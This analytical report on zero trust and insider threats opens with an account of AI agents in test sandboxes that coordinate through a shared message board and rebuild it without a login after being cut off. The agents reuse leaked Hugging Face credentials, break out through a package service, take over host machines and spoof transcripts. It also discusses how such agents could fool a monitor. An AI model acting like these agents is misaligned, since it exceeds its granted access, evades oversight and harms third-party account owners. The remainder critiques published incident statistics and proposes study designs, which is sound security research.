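Sharing a credential went against the most basic advice in the guidance. If each agent had had its own identity and storage, the agents could not have read one another's notes so easily, and responders could have traced each note to its author. But after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, the agents rebuilt the message board through a part of the service that required no login, contrary to NIST's rule that authentication comes before access.

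Short-lived credentials would have helped at Hugging Face. The agents found 14 users' credentials exposed on the public internet, and the credentials still worked. Hugging Face's systems could not easily distinguish the agents from the accounts' owners.

The larger gap was between the package service and the internet. OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet but let them use a service with internet access. When agents exploited flaws in that service, no second barrier stopped them. A separate firewall that let the service contact only approved package sites might have stopped them even after the service failed.

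An invented example shows why a second barrier works best when agents can't communicate. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1200 ≈ 70%.

With two independent barriers and agents that can't share discoveries, a single agent has to get through both, and the chance of a breach falls to about 0.1%. If the agents share every discovery, all of them can pass the first barrier as soon as one does, and then all of them can try the second. This raises the chance of a breach to about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The message board may therefore have removed most of the benefit of having several barriers.

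People also had chances to stop the agents. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other warnings. As in the Ding case at Google, some of the evidence was available long before anyone acted on it. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails used in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests.

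The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. METR wants outside researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### Whether proof of what code ran would have mattered

Attestation would have done little to prevent the first message board. OpenAI was running the model it meant to run, in a sandbox it had set up, and the agents used a credential it had given them. A signed measurement of this software could have been valid while the agents exchanged notes. A zero-knowledge proof would only have confirmed that the model had computed its actions correctly.

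Verifiable compute might have helped after 26 June, when agents with administrator rights added their own programs to the package service. Regularly comparing the service's software with an approved list could have exposed the additions before the outage on 4 July. The service would have had to refuse any unapproved addition while it was running to block them.

Trustworthy records would have mattered more to the investigators. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. If a system outside the agents' control had signed each record as it was made, they could have detected later changes. The signature would not have shown whether an agent's original statement was true.

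AEGIS might have caught some of the agents' coordination, because it checks shared files for signs that one agent is reading what another has written. But these agents communicated through a network service that a normal profile would have permitted. AEGIS also relies on an operating system that the agent can't take over. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes, so they might have been able to change what a monitor running there reported. A monitor for agents this capable would have to run on a machine they can't reach.

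## Published figures for fewer insider incidents, traced to their sources

The cases so far mostly show whether a control can stop an insider. The claim that zero trust has reduced insider incidents rests instead on published percentages, some of which sound precise, such as a 25% fall at a named company.

### What a percentage needs behind it

Tracing a figure means following its citations until one of them leads to the people who did the counting. Their account should answer four questions:

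1. Who counted the incidents, and did they sell, buy or run the control?
2. What did they count as an insider incident?
3. Which period came before the change, and which came after?
4. Which similar organisations without the control did they use for comparison?

Suppose a company had *I*₀ insider incidents among *n*₀ employees in the year before it adopted zero trust, and *I*₁ among *n*₁ employees in the year after. The reduction in the rate is

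*R* = 1 − (*I*₁/*n*₁) / (*I*₀/*n*₀).

If incidents fell from 40 to 30 while the staff shrank from 8,000 to 6,000, *R* is zero because both fell by 25%. If the staff stayed the same, *R* is 25%, but similar companies without zero trust may have improved too. If the incident rate at those companies fell by 20% over the same period, zero trust might explain a reduction of 1 − 0.75/0.80, or about 6%.

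The raw counts matter because a 25% fall can mean only one fewer incident. The table below shows how often chance alone would produce a fall at least this large, assuming incidents occur independently and the underlying rate stays at the earlier level.

| Incidents before and after | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 4, then 3 | 43% |
| 40, then 30 | 6% |
| 400, then 300 | Less than one in a million |

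A reader who knows only the percentage can't tell which row applies.

### The figures in Hasan's paper

*Enhancing Enterprise Security with Zero Trust Architecture* (Hasan, 2024) gives several percentages for insider incidents. The paper covers company networks in general, not AI. Hasan reviewed case studies and industry reports rather than counting incidents, and concluded that zero trust leads to "measurable reductions" in insider threats.

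| Subject | Reported fall | Source that Hasan cites |
|---|---|---|
| Cimpress, a printing company | 25% in insider incidents | Reference 20 |
| A financial institution, in the literature review and a summary table | 35% in insider threats | Reference 12 |
| A North American financial institution, in the discussion of insiders | 40% in insider incidents | Reference 12 |
| A financial institution, in the advice on least privilege | 30% in insider incidents | Reference 12 |
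| A healthcare provider that used behavioural analytics | 25% in insider threats | Google's M-Trends report |
| Healthcare, in the discussion of insiders | 45% in the risk of insider threats | Google's M-Trends report |
| Machine-learning tools that analyse behaviour | 30% in insider incidents | Gudala and others (2021) |

The bank's figures are hard to reconcile. Hasan never names the institution, so the three passages may describe different banks or different measures. Hasan may also have attached a number to the wrong outcome, since the paper elsewhere reports a 40% fall in phishing at the North American institution and a 35% fall in lateral movement. The healthcare figures raise a similar doubt, because Hasan also reports a 45% fall in data breaches.

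Hasan gives no incident counts, dates or baseline for either Cimpress or the bank, so a reader can't calculate *R* or tell whether the change was larger than chance would produce.

The paper also describes a pie chart of the "proportion" of insider threats before and after zero trust, and cites it as showing a 35–40% reduction in insider incidents. The proportion can fall even if the number of insider incidents doesn't. For example, if a company had 20 insider incidents out of 100 in one year and 20 out of 160 in the next, the insiders' share would fall by 37.5%, from 20% to 12.5%, entirely because of more attacks by outsiders.

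### Where the references lead

Reference 20, the source for Cimpress, is *A Blockchain-Inspired Attribute-Based Zero-Trust Access Control Model for IoT* (Awan, Azad and colleagues, 2023), a paper about connected devices such as cameras and door locks. It proposes a system that gives every device a trust score. The score falls when a device departs from its usual behaviour, and a new device may contact only others in its own zone until it reaches a certain age. In the paper's worked example, a smart lock requests a picture of the person at the door from a camera.

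Awan and colleagues evaluate the design by argument. They imagine an attacker who plants a device in a smart home and explain which of their eight sample rules would hinder the attack. They never mention Cimpress, a 25% reduction or a count of incidents at any company, so the paper doesn't support the figure that Hasan cites it for.

Reference 12, the source for the bank, is harder to identify. Hasan lists it as a 2020 article by Mehraj and Banday on "trust evaluation mechanisms" in zero-trust clouds, but the volume, issue, article number and web address in the citation belong to a different article. According to the contents page of Mathematics' *Volume 9, Issue 11* (2021), article 1287 is by Kelemen and others and presents a method for choosing expert advisers for smart-city projects. Its abstract does not mention zero trust, banks or insiders.

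A search for the exact title in Hasan's list found no paper of that name. Hasan may have meant *Establishing a Zero Trust Strategy in Cloud Computing Environment*, a 2020 conference paper by Mehraj and Banday. Its catalogue keywords include "conceptual zero trust strategy", and its abstract opens with the question of how cloud customers and providers come to trust each other. That opening makes the paper an unlikely source of a bank's incident counts but does not rule it out.

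Hasan also cites a survey of zero trust by Kang and others for some of the bank's figures, and cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches for the pie chart. These documents may contain the numbers, as may the Google report cited for the healthcare figures, but a reader would have to search for them because Hasan gives no page references.

As the paper stands, the reference for the 25% doesn't confirm it, but this doesn't show that Hasan made the number up. The numbering may have shifted during editing, and the real source for Cimpress may have dropped out of the list. The list has at least one ordinary mistake, since the same paper appears as both number 18 and number 22. Hasan cites number 22 for a smart-city project with thousands of sensors, although its title is about remote access to several clouds. Reference 20, the work by Awan and colleagues, also appears in a passage on using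 blockchains to trace access requests, where it fits well.

### What Cimpress has published

In *Case Study*, an article for the professional association ISACA, Teitler-Santullo (2021) reports Cimpress's account of its use of zero trust, as given by its security chief, Iftach Ian Amit. Hasan does not list the article but may have read it, since both texts call Cimpress a "mass customization" company and recommend "environment-agnostic" tools.

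The text of the article has no count or percentage for insider incidents. Amit reports several other improvements:

- The average time to detect a suspicious event had fallen every year and now came to hours.
- Employees made fewer requests to reset their passwords.
- Hired testers and the company's own had to work harder, and use more advanced techniques, to break in.

The testers' results come closest to evidence about misuse, because a tester can act as a dishonest employee. Amit considered the details too risky to publish. Cimpress was also tracking reductions in "unauthorized or risky access requests" from its businesses. Hasan reports a 30% fall in unauthorised access attempts at Cimpress, which sounds like the same measure, but Teitler-Santullo gives no number for the reductions.

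Even a genuine company-wide figure would be hard to interpret. Cimpress had more than 16,000 employees in dozens of businesses. Each business chose its own technology, and the parent company could recommend zero trust but did not require it. Every business had a second login factor, but the zero-trust login and device protection covered only 8,000 to 9,000 people. If the 25% covers everyone, it mixes people who had the full set of controls with people who had only the second login factor, who might otherwise have made a useful comparison group.

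The article is not independent evidence either. Amit ran the programme, and Teitler-Santullo advised security vendors and had co-written a beginner's book on zero trust. They would know the subject well but had no reason to look hard for failures.

A second account, Varonis' *How Cimpress Secures Cloud Identities Across Multiple SaaS and Cloud Environments*, promotes the supplier's own software, which alerts Cimpress to insider threats and misused access. Cimpress first removed many unused accounts, reduced excessive permissions and eliminated "shadow admins", people whose administrator powers the company had overlooked. This is a sensible use of least privilege, and Cimpress could easily have counted the accounts and permissions it removed. Varonis gives no such count and no figure for insider incidents. The new alerts might even have increased the number of recorded incidents.

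The 25% could come from an unpublished report or a conversation with somebody at Cimpress, but Hasan mentions neither. No known incident count supports the figure, so other writers shouldn't repeat it as a finding until a source turns up.

### The 83% from DXC and Microsoft

Some figures are easy to trace but don't measure insider incidents specifically. Microsoft and the IT services company DXC Technology published a report on zero trust in 2025. Mitchell (2025), in *Zero Trust cuts incidents but firms slow to adopt AI security*, reports its main finding, that 83% of organisations using zero trust had reduced their number of security incidents.

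DXC and Microsoft interviewed more than 100 experts on four continents. The 83% covers only those whose organisations used zero trust, and Mitchell does not report how many there were. He also omits the wording of the question, the period it covered and any comparison with organisations without zero trust. "Security incidents" would include viruses and attacks from outside, so the figure could be accurate even if insider incidents had not changed.

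The 83% figure also doesn't measure the size of a reduction. Suppose 100 organisations each had 10 incidents a year, and after adopting zero trust, 83 of them had 9 and the other 17 had 20. Then 83% would have reduced their incidents, but the total would have risen from 1,000 to 1,087.

Timing can produce a similar figure even when a control does nothing. Suppose a company averages 10 incidents a year, with random variation from one year to the next. After an unusually bad year with 14, its directors decide to adopt zero trust. If the control has no effect, the chance of fewer than 14 incidents in the following year is

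Σ *e*^(−10) 10^*k* / *k*! ≈ 86%,

where *k* runs from 0 to 13. The expected number is 10, which is 29% below the bad year. A survey of many such companies would find that 86% of them had fewer incidents after adopting a useless control, and that the average fall was 29%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could affect any before-and-after figure, including Hasan's, if companies tend to buy security after a scare. A comparison group of companies that had an equally bad year but changed nothing would reveal it.

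Readers can't tell from the percentage whether this happened in the DXC and Microsoft survey. The experts may have compared several years of careful records or answered from memory. People who recommended or ran a costly programme also have a reason to remember it as a success.

Both publishers sell what they studied. In the same article, DXC's Dawn-Marie Vaughan promotes the company's help with zero trust, and Microsoft's Alex Simons recommends "consolidating around the Microsoft stack". Their commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, and some other results are less convenient for a seller, such as the 66% of organisations that named old systems as their biggest obstacle. But the 83% is best read as a sign that most of the interviewed users were satisfied.

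### Nearly a third of attacks, by estimate

Zscaler, which sells zero-trust products, published a larger study with the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. According to ITPro's *Research shows the financial benefits of implementing zero trust*, the researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of cyber incidents and estimated that properly implemented zero trust could prevent nearly a third of attacks worldwide, saving up to $465 billion a year.

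| Group | Share of incidents judged avoidable |
|---|---|
| Europe | 41% |
| North America | 31% |
| The largest companies, in 2023 | Up to 60% |
| Finance and insurance, mining, and utilities | At least 20% |

A collection of this size avoids the problem of small counts, where a drop from four incidents to three appears as a 25% reduction. It also covers many industries, whereas a case study usually describes one satisfied customer. But the researchers' assessment that past incidents were "potentially preventable" is a judgement about what would have happened under different conditions. Nobody counted attacks before and after companies adopted zero trust.

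Such a judgement depends on how well the assessor expects the control to work. Linwei Ding stole confidential files from Google even though the company already checked its staff's devices and required a second login factor. An assessor who knew only that an employee had copied confidential files might mark the case as avoidable, because zero trust restricts employees' access. Studying incidents at companies that already use zero trust would help to correct such optimism.

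The estimate also applies only to controls that are "properly implemented". If, for example, only 60% of adopters set up the controls well and the rest gained nothing, an estimate of one third would shrink to 20%. Blocked attackers might also try another route, which is hard to account for when assessing past incidents.

ITPro reports breakdowns by region, company size and industry, but none by whether an insider was involved. If insiders caused 5% of the North American incidents, zero trust could reach the overall 31% by preventing none of those and 32.6% of the others, or all of those and 27.4% of the others. The 31% figure therefore gives almost no information about insiders. Zscaler's Stephen Singh stressed companies' "external attack surface", the systems that outsiders can reach, and ITPro highlighted the growth of ransomware.

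One security chief, quoted by ITPro, called the study "independent validation". Marsh McLennan's participation adds some credibility, since a broker needs to understand which companies suffer losses, and Scott Stransky, who heads its cyber-risk centre, led the study. But Zscaler gains from a high estimate, so a reader would need to know who paid for the work and who decided which incidents were avoidable. The figure is also an estimate, not a measurement.

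ITPro's article shows how a figure can change as writers repeat it. Its subheading describes zero trust as "shown to drastically reduce" the number of incidents, but the text reports only that zero trust could have averted them. According to the article, companies with over $1 billion in revenue have the most to gain, yet it applies the 60% figure to companies with over $100 billion. Far fewer companies pass the second threshold, so readers should check the original study before using the 60% figure.

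The article also reports that zero trust can make insurance cheaper, and that some underwriters consider it when they assess a company's risk. Insurers' prices deserve attention because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But companies that adopt zero trust may also be more careful in other ways, and a discount could reflect all of those habits, since an insurer can price the company correctly without knowing which one prevented the losses.

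### Figures for verifiable compute

The same four questions apply to verifiable compute. EQTY Lab's figures for its product cover speed and how common supply-chain attacks are. The company attributes the attack figure to unnamed studies, so readers can't tell who produced it.

Deciding what to count would also be difficult. A company could count the jobs its system halted because the code or data did not match an approved list. That total would include honest mistakes, such as an engineer loading last month's dataset, and leave out an employee who copied the weights without running an unapproved job. A fall in halted jobs could mean fewer people were tampering, engineers had learned to use the system, or insiders had found a way around it. Investigating every halted job would separate the mistakes from the tampering, but finding insiders who avoided the system would take other evidence, such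 as network records or a colleague's report.

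## What independent studies have measured

Menard and colleagues tested how well zero-trust principles explain a decade of data breaches, using breach records rather than users' opinions. Two of the three researchers work at the University of Texas at San Antonio, and the third works for a US Army research command. The Army supported the study.

### From 10,262 incidents to a regression

The incidents come from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection in which the telecoms company Verizon describes breaches in a standard vocabulary. It held 10,262 incidents in April 2024, nearly all from 2014 or later. It doesn't show which victims used zero trust, so the researchers built a chain of links between the incidents and zero-trust defences:

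1. Each incident has labels for what the attacker did, such as using stolen credentials.
2. Each label corresponds to one or more techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of 527 attack techniques and sub-techniques.
3. MITRE's list of countermeasures, D3FEND, shows which defences work against which techniques.
4. A 2022 report from F5, a company that sells security products, assigns five groups of these defences to zero trust. Hardening, for example, stands for least privilege and explicit verification.

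The researchers then counted how many of 9,477 incidents each technique appeared in. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than simple chance would produce:

ln(expected count) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the technique belongs to category *j*, for instance because D3FEND lists an eviction defence against it, and 0 otherwise. A coefficient *β* multiplies the expected count by *e*^*β*. Among the rarer techniques, eviction had a coefficient of −0.478, so those with an eviction defence appeared about 38% less often than otherwise similar ones.

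| Defence | 200 rarer techniques (1–500 appearances) | 92 commoner techniques (900–2,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | No significant link | 26% fewer |
| Detection | No significant link | No significant link |
| Isolation | No significant link | 16% fewer |
| Deception | 69% more | 27% more |
| Eviction | 38% fewer | No significant link |

The results for hardening and isolation look encouraging because these techniques are closest to what most people mean by zero trust. They are also among the most statistically significant in the table, with p-values below 0.001. The evidence for the two links among the rarer techniques is weaker, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.040. If no real links existed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

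The regression left out the 62 most common techniques, each of which appeared more than 7,100 times. Menard and colleagues considered 62 too small a sample, but each of these techniques appeared in roughly three-quarters or more of incidents. Three-quarters of attackers probably did not use all 62. It is more likely that a few very common labels each correspond to many techniques, and the method marks all of those techniques as present. If so, techniques that share a label are not separate observations, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

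The table for the more common techniques also appears to contain a misprint. It gives the same baseline as the table for the rarer techniques, *β*₀ = 3.640, which means an expected count of about 38. Adding every positive coefficient in the table raises the expected count to only about 207, yet every technique in that group appeared at least 900 times. Somebody probably copied the row from the table for the rarer techniques. The other coefficients may still be right, and the researchers have published their code, so this should be easy to check.

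A larger difficulty is how to interpret the signs of the regression coefficients. Menard and colleagues take the lower attack counts for hardening as evidence that companies apply it reasonably well. They suggest that the higher counts for deception could mean that decoys are attracting attackers, though they call for more research. If both fewer and more attacks can be read as success, the regression is unlikely to provide evidence against zero trust. Also, the fact that D3FEND lists a defence against a technique doesn't show that any victim had installed it.

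### What is missing from a list of victims

Even a perfect record of breached firms couldn't show that zero trust lowers the number of breaches. Suppose that 30% of the victims in a database had adopted zero trust. Whether that is good or bad depends on how common zero trust is among all firms, including those with no breach. If a share *b* of victims and a share *a* of all firms have adopted it, adopters suffer breaches at

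[*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

times the rate of other firms, counting one breach per victim. With *b* fixed at 30%, the same database fits all of these situations:

| Adopters among all firms | Adopters' breach rate compared with other firms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 times as high |
| 30% | The same |
| 60% | 71% lower |

Menard and colleagues had neither *a* nor *b*. They inferred failures of zero trust from successful attacks. They acknowledge that their data leave out undetected breaches, but the absence of firms without breaches matters at least as much.

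An appendix to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's own statistics. A case enters the data only if an attack succeeds, somebody notices it, and the record meets Verizon's quality rules and reaches one of its contributors. A finding that 48% of breaches involved ransomware therefore doesn't mean a firm has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

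The regression also combines insiders and outsiders. It is best used to suggest which controls to test first, and hardening and isolation are sensible candidates.

### A survey of 136 papers

Controlled tests could provide what breach records lack, but academic research on zero trust contains few realistic ones, according to *The Erosion of Cybersecurity Zero-Trust Principles Through Generative AI* (Xu, Gondal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from RMIT University in Australia and Massey University in New Zealand, found 978 records published between January 2022 and August 2024 with "zero trust" or a variant in the title or keywords, and kept 136 primary studies. They excluded preprints, company white papers and studies with no empirical evidence, so the 136 should be better than the field as a whole.

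Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that 98% of the studies offered partial or no real-world validation. In their evaluation, however, 98.54% is the share of studies that didn't fully cover three steps: deciding when to verify a request, deciding how, and checking that the verification worked. A design could cover all three without anyone installing it, so the abstract seems to attach the number to the wrong shortcoming. The general criticism is still believable, because Xu and colleagues describe many studies that propose a system without testing it at a realistic scale.

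They also asked how insider threats had changed as organisations adopted zero trust, and concluded that none of the studies answered the question. One study applied zero trust to insiders in smart electricity grids, but did not evaluate in detail whether the design would work in a large system. None focused on algorithms that compare a person's behaviour with their usual pattern, which would be especially useful against insiders. Part of this gap may be due to the search, which could have missed papers on detecting dishonest employees that don't use the words "zero trust".

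The survey found no studies of "enclave-based deployment" either, a category in which it includes TEEs, so it doesn't compare insider incidents with and without verifiable compute. Plenty of research on TEEs could exist under other names.

Xu and colleagues scored each study on six criteria, including rigour, replicability and practicality. To get full marks for practicality, a study had to report measures such as response time and processor use. None of the criteria covered whether incidents fell, so a study of a zero-trust system could get a perfect score without counting incidents.

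They also worry that generative AI could make older results obsolete. Generated faces and documents might pass a company's identity checks on new employees, and artificial activity might gradually shift a monitoring system's baseline for normal behaviour. If so, a control that worked against insiders and impostors in 2022 would need testing again.

### Two counts of insider incidents

Measuring a reduction in insider incidents also requires a count of how many occur. Verizon combines anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security companies. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, where an incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of these incidents were breaches, in which data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised.

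Insiders took part in 12% of the breaches Verizon counted, or about 2,700. Most of them made mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Verizon classifies 1,750 breaches as miscellaneous errors and 766 as privilege misuse, its category for intentional abuse of access.

Even misuse is often not malicious. Among misuse breaches with a known motive, Verizon found that 60% were for convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%. If those percentages held for all 766 misuse breaches, about 250 would involve money and about 30 espionage, out of more than 22,000 breaches of every kind.

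The Ponemon survey's average of 13.8 incidents of negligence or error per organisation implies nearly 4,900 such incidents a year across 354 organisations. By contrast, Verizon's contributors supplied 1,757 incidents worldwide in the miscellaneous errors category.

| | Verizon | Ponemon |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contributors' case records | A survey of organisations that had all had a material insider incident |
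| Outsider using an employee's account | External attacker | Insider incident |

Verizon's stricter inclusion rules probably explain much of the difference in reported mistakes. Except for denial-of-service attacks and some confirmed breaches, Verizon includes a case only if it has at least seven recorded details. Many small errors that a manager would mention in a survey are never recorded in that much detail.

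The studies also differ in how they count stolen accounts. Verizon analysed how attackers first got in for 19,905 breaches and found that 13%, or about 2,600, began with the abuse of credentials. If Verizon counted all of these as insider incidents, its insider total would nearly double. Ponemon's definition would probably add fewer, because some of the credentials may have belonged to customers or suppliers.

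Neither source is fully independent. Verizon sells security services, and DTEX, which sponsors the Ponemon survey, also contributes data to Verizon's report. Both sources are still useful for showing how much the total depends on the definition.

Verizon analysed 4.28 million alerts from data loss prevention systems about employees who sent data to untrusted destinations without malice. Unauthorised use of AI tools was the third most common such action, four times as frequent as a year earlier, and source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to these tools. A company that counted every alert as an insider incident could report a large fall in incidents by approving an AI service its staff already used.

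### When the share falls and the number rises

The share of breaches involving insiders fell from 18% to 12% in Verizon's 2026 report. Privilege misuse accounted for 8% of breaches in the 2024 report, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026, according to Verizon's summary. These figures alone do not show that better access controls caused the declines.

But the total number of breaches also grew. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives 12,195 breaches for the previous report. The number involving insiders therefore rose from about 2,200 to about 2,700, even though their share fell by a third. Misuse breaches fell by only about 10%, from roughly 850 to 766, while their share more than halved.

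Even the 10% figure may not be accurate, because Verizon attributes some of the decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data and in how well those contributors can detect malicious insiders. Verizon also doesn't know how many people worked at the organisations its contributors could observe, so nobody can turn its totals into a rate per employee.

NetClean, which monitors work computers and contributed to the report, found that about one employee in 500 had opened material that could expose them to blackmail. The finding covers almost 270,000 machines and is one of the few figures in the report with a proper denominator. At that rate, an AI developer with 500 people who can access its weights would expect to have about one such employee. This helps in judging risk, but NetClean did not count how many of these employees were actually coerced.

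### How many incidents a fair test needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups of firms over the same number of firm-years, one with a new control and one without. Let *r* be the rate of incidents with the control divided by the rate without it, so that *r* is 0.75 for a 25% fall. If incidents occur independently, the group without the control needs about

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

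recorded incidents. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a 25% fall, *N* is about 220, and the group with the control would record about 165.

The number of firms needed then depends on how often incidents happen. The last two columns below show the firm-years needed in each group if firms without the control average two incidents a year or one every ten years, respectively. The second rate is that of weight thefts at the invented developer in the opening section.

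| True fall | Incidents without the control | Incidents with it | Firm-years per side at 2 a year | Firm-years per side at 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 25 | 490 |
| 25% | 220 | 165 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 | 745 | 14,900 |

A study is therefore feasible for ordinary insider incidents but not for stolen weights. Even with ten such developers in each group, detecting the effect of a control that halved thefts would take 49 years.

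These are also minimum figures, because incidents cluster. Verizon's contributors consistently find that a small group of employees causes many of the policy violations, and some firms presumably have more of these employees than others. If the variation between firms were three times what independent incidents would produce, the study would need about three times as much data, or 330 firm-years in each group to detect a 25% fall.

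### How better monitoring hides an improvement

The formula counts recorded incidents, which better monitoring can increase. Suppose a firm has 100 insider incidents a year and notices 40% of them. It then adopts zero trust, which prevents a quarter of the incidents and improves the logs enough to reveal 60% of the rest. The recorded number rises from 40 to 45, even though the true number falls from 100 to 75.

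If incidents fall by 25% but the chance of noticing each one rises by a third, the number recorded stays the same. Verizon recommends that companies review the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who leaves, which could easily raise detection by that much. According to Verizon, these reviews have caught numerous breaches that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Recorded incidents can also fall without any change in what employees do, such as when a company moves its files to a service that its monitoring doesn't cover.

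Researchers can estimate the chance of detection by staging many harmless incidents, such as a tester copying marked files to an outside account. In the example above, the true detection rate rises by a factor of 1.5. With 50 staged incidents before the change and 50 after it, the 95% range for that factor would be about 1.0 to 2.3, which is too wide to reveal a 25% fall in real incidents. With 880 before and 880 after, the range would narrow to about 1.36 to 1.65. A group of 110 firms could reach that number with only eight staged incidents each before the change and eight after it.

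### A study that could be done

Cyber insurers would be good partners for a first study. Their records include customers that made no claim, which breach databases leave out. Their questionnaires ask about security controls, and Verizon notes that the questions often reflect what insurers have learned from past claims. Researchers could compare insider claims at firms with and without a given control, after matching the firms by industry, size and earlier claims.

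This would be cheap, but firms that adopt the control may be more careful in general, and many small incidents would never lead to a claim. A stronger study would assign the control at random:

1. Through insurers, recruit about 660 firms that want a particular control but don't have it yet. Least privilege would be a good choice, because limiting permissions helps against about 65% of the ATT&CK techniques for gaining credentials or extra permissions, on Verizon's count.
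2. Install the same monitoring at every firm and record incidents for a year. This shows each firm's usual rate and lets the first wave of newly noticed incidents pass.
3. Choose half the firms at random to receive the control at once. The others receive it a year later, so nobody has to give it up permanently.
4. Inspect the control instead of asking whether the firm has it. In one dataset that Verizon analysed, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a cloud platform with the second login factor switched off.
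5. Have assessors who don't know which group a firm belongs to sort each incident as malicious, careless or the result of a stolen account. Record the number of people with access at every firm.
6. Stage the same number of harmless incidents in both groups to check that they detect equally well.

The researchers should publish their plan before the study and the raw counts after it, and their funding should come from someone who neither sells nor runs the control. They should also keep other security changes the same in both groups.

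If firms averaged two insider incidents a year, following 330 firms in each group for one year would be enough to detect a 25% fall in all insider incidents combined, even with the clustering assumed above. Detecting the same fall in malicious theft alone would require about ten times as many firms if one incident in ten were malicious. Companies may also hesitate to share such embarrassing records, although Verizon's contributors already share theirs anonymously.

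Verifiable compute needs a different comparison, because its benefits depend on which insider it excludes. A cloud company could offer free confidential computing to a random half of its interested customers and count how often its administrators viewed or copied customers' data without permission in each half. If only half of those offered the service accepted it, and it halved incidents among them, incidents would fall by 25% across the whole group offered it. To detect that fall, the study would need 220 incidents in the group not offered the service, rather than 49. Researchers would still have to compare everyone offered the service with everyone not offered it, because the customers who accept may have the most valuable data.

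An AI developer could test signed records of training in a similar way. It could require approved hashes for the code and data in a random half of its training jobs, while testers tried to slip a harmless altered dataset into jobs in both halves. If the testers succeeded in 60% of attempts without the rule and 40% with it, about 95 attempts in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test could be finished in months. It would measure how well the rule stops a determined tester, but not how many employees try to tamper.
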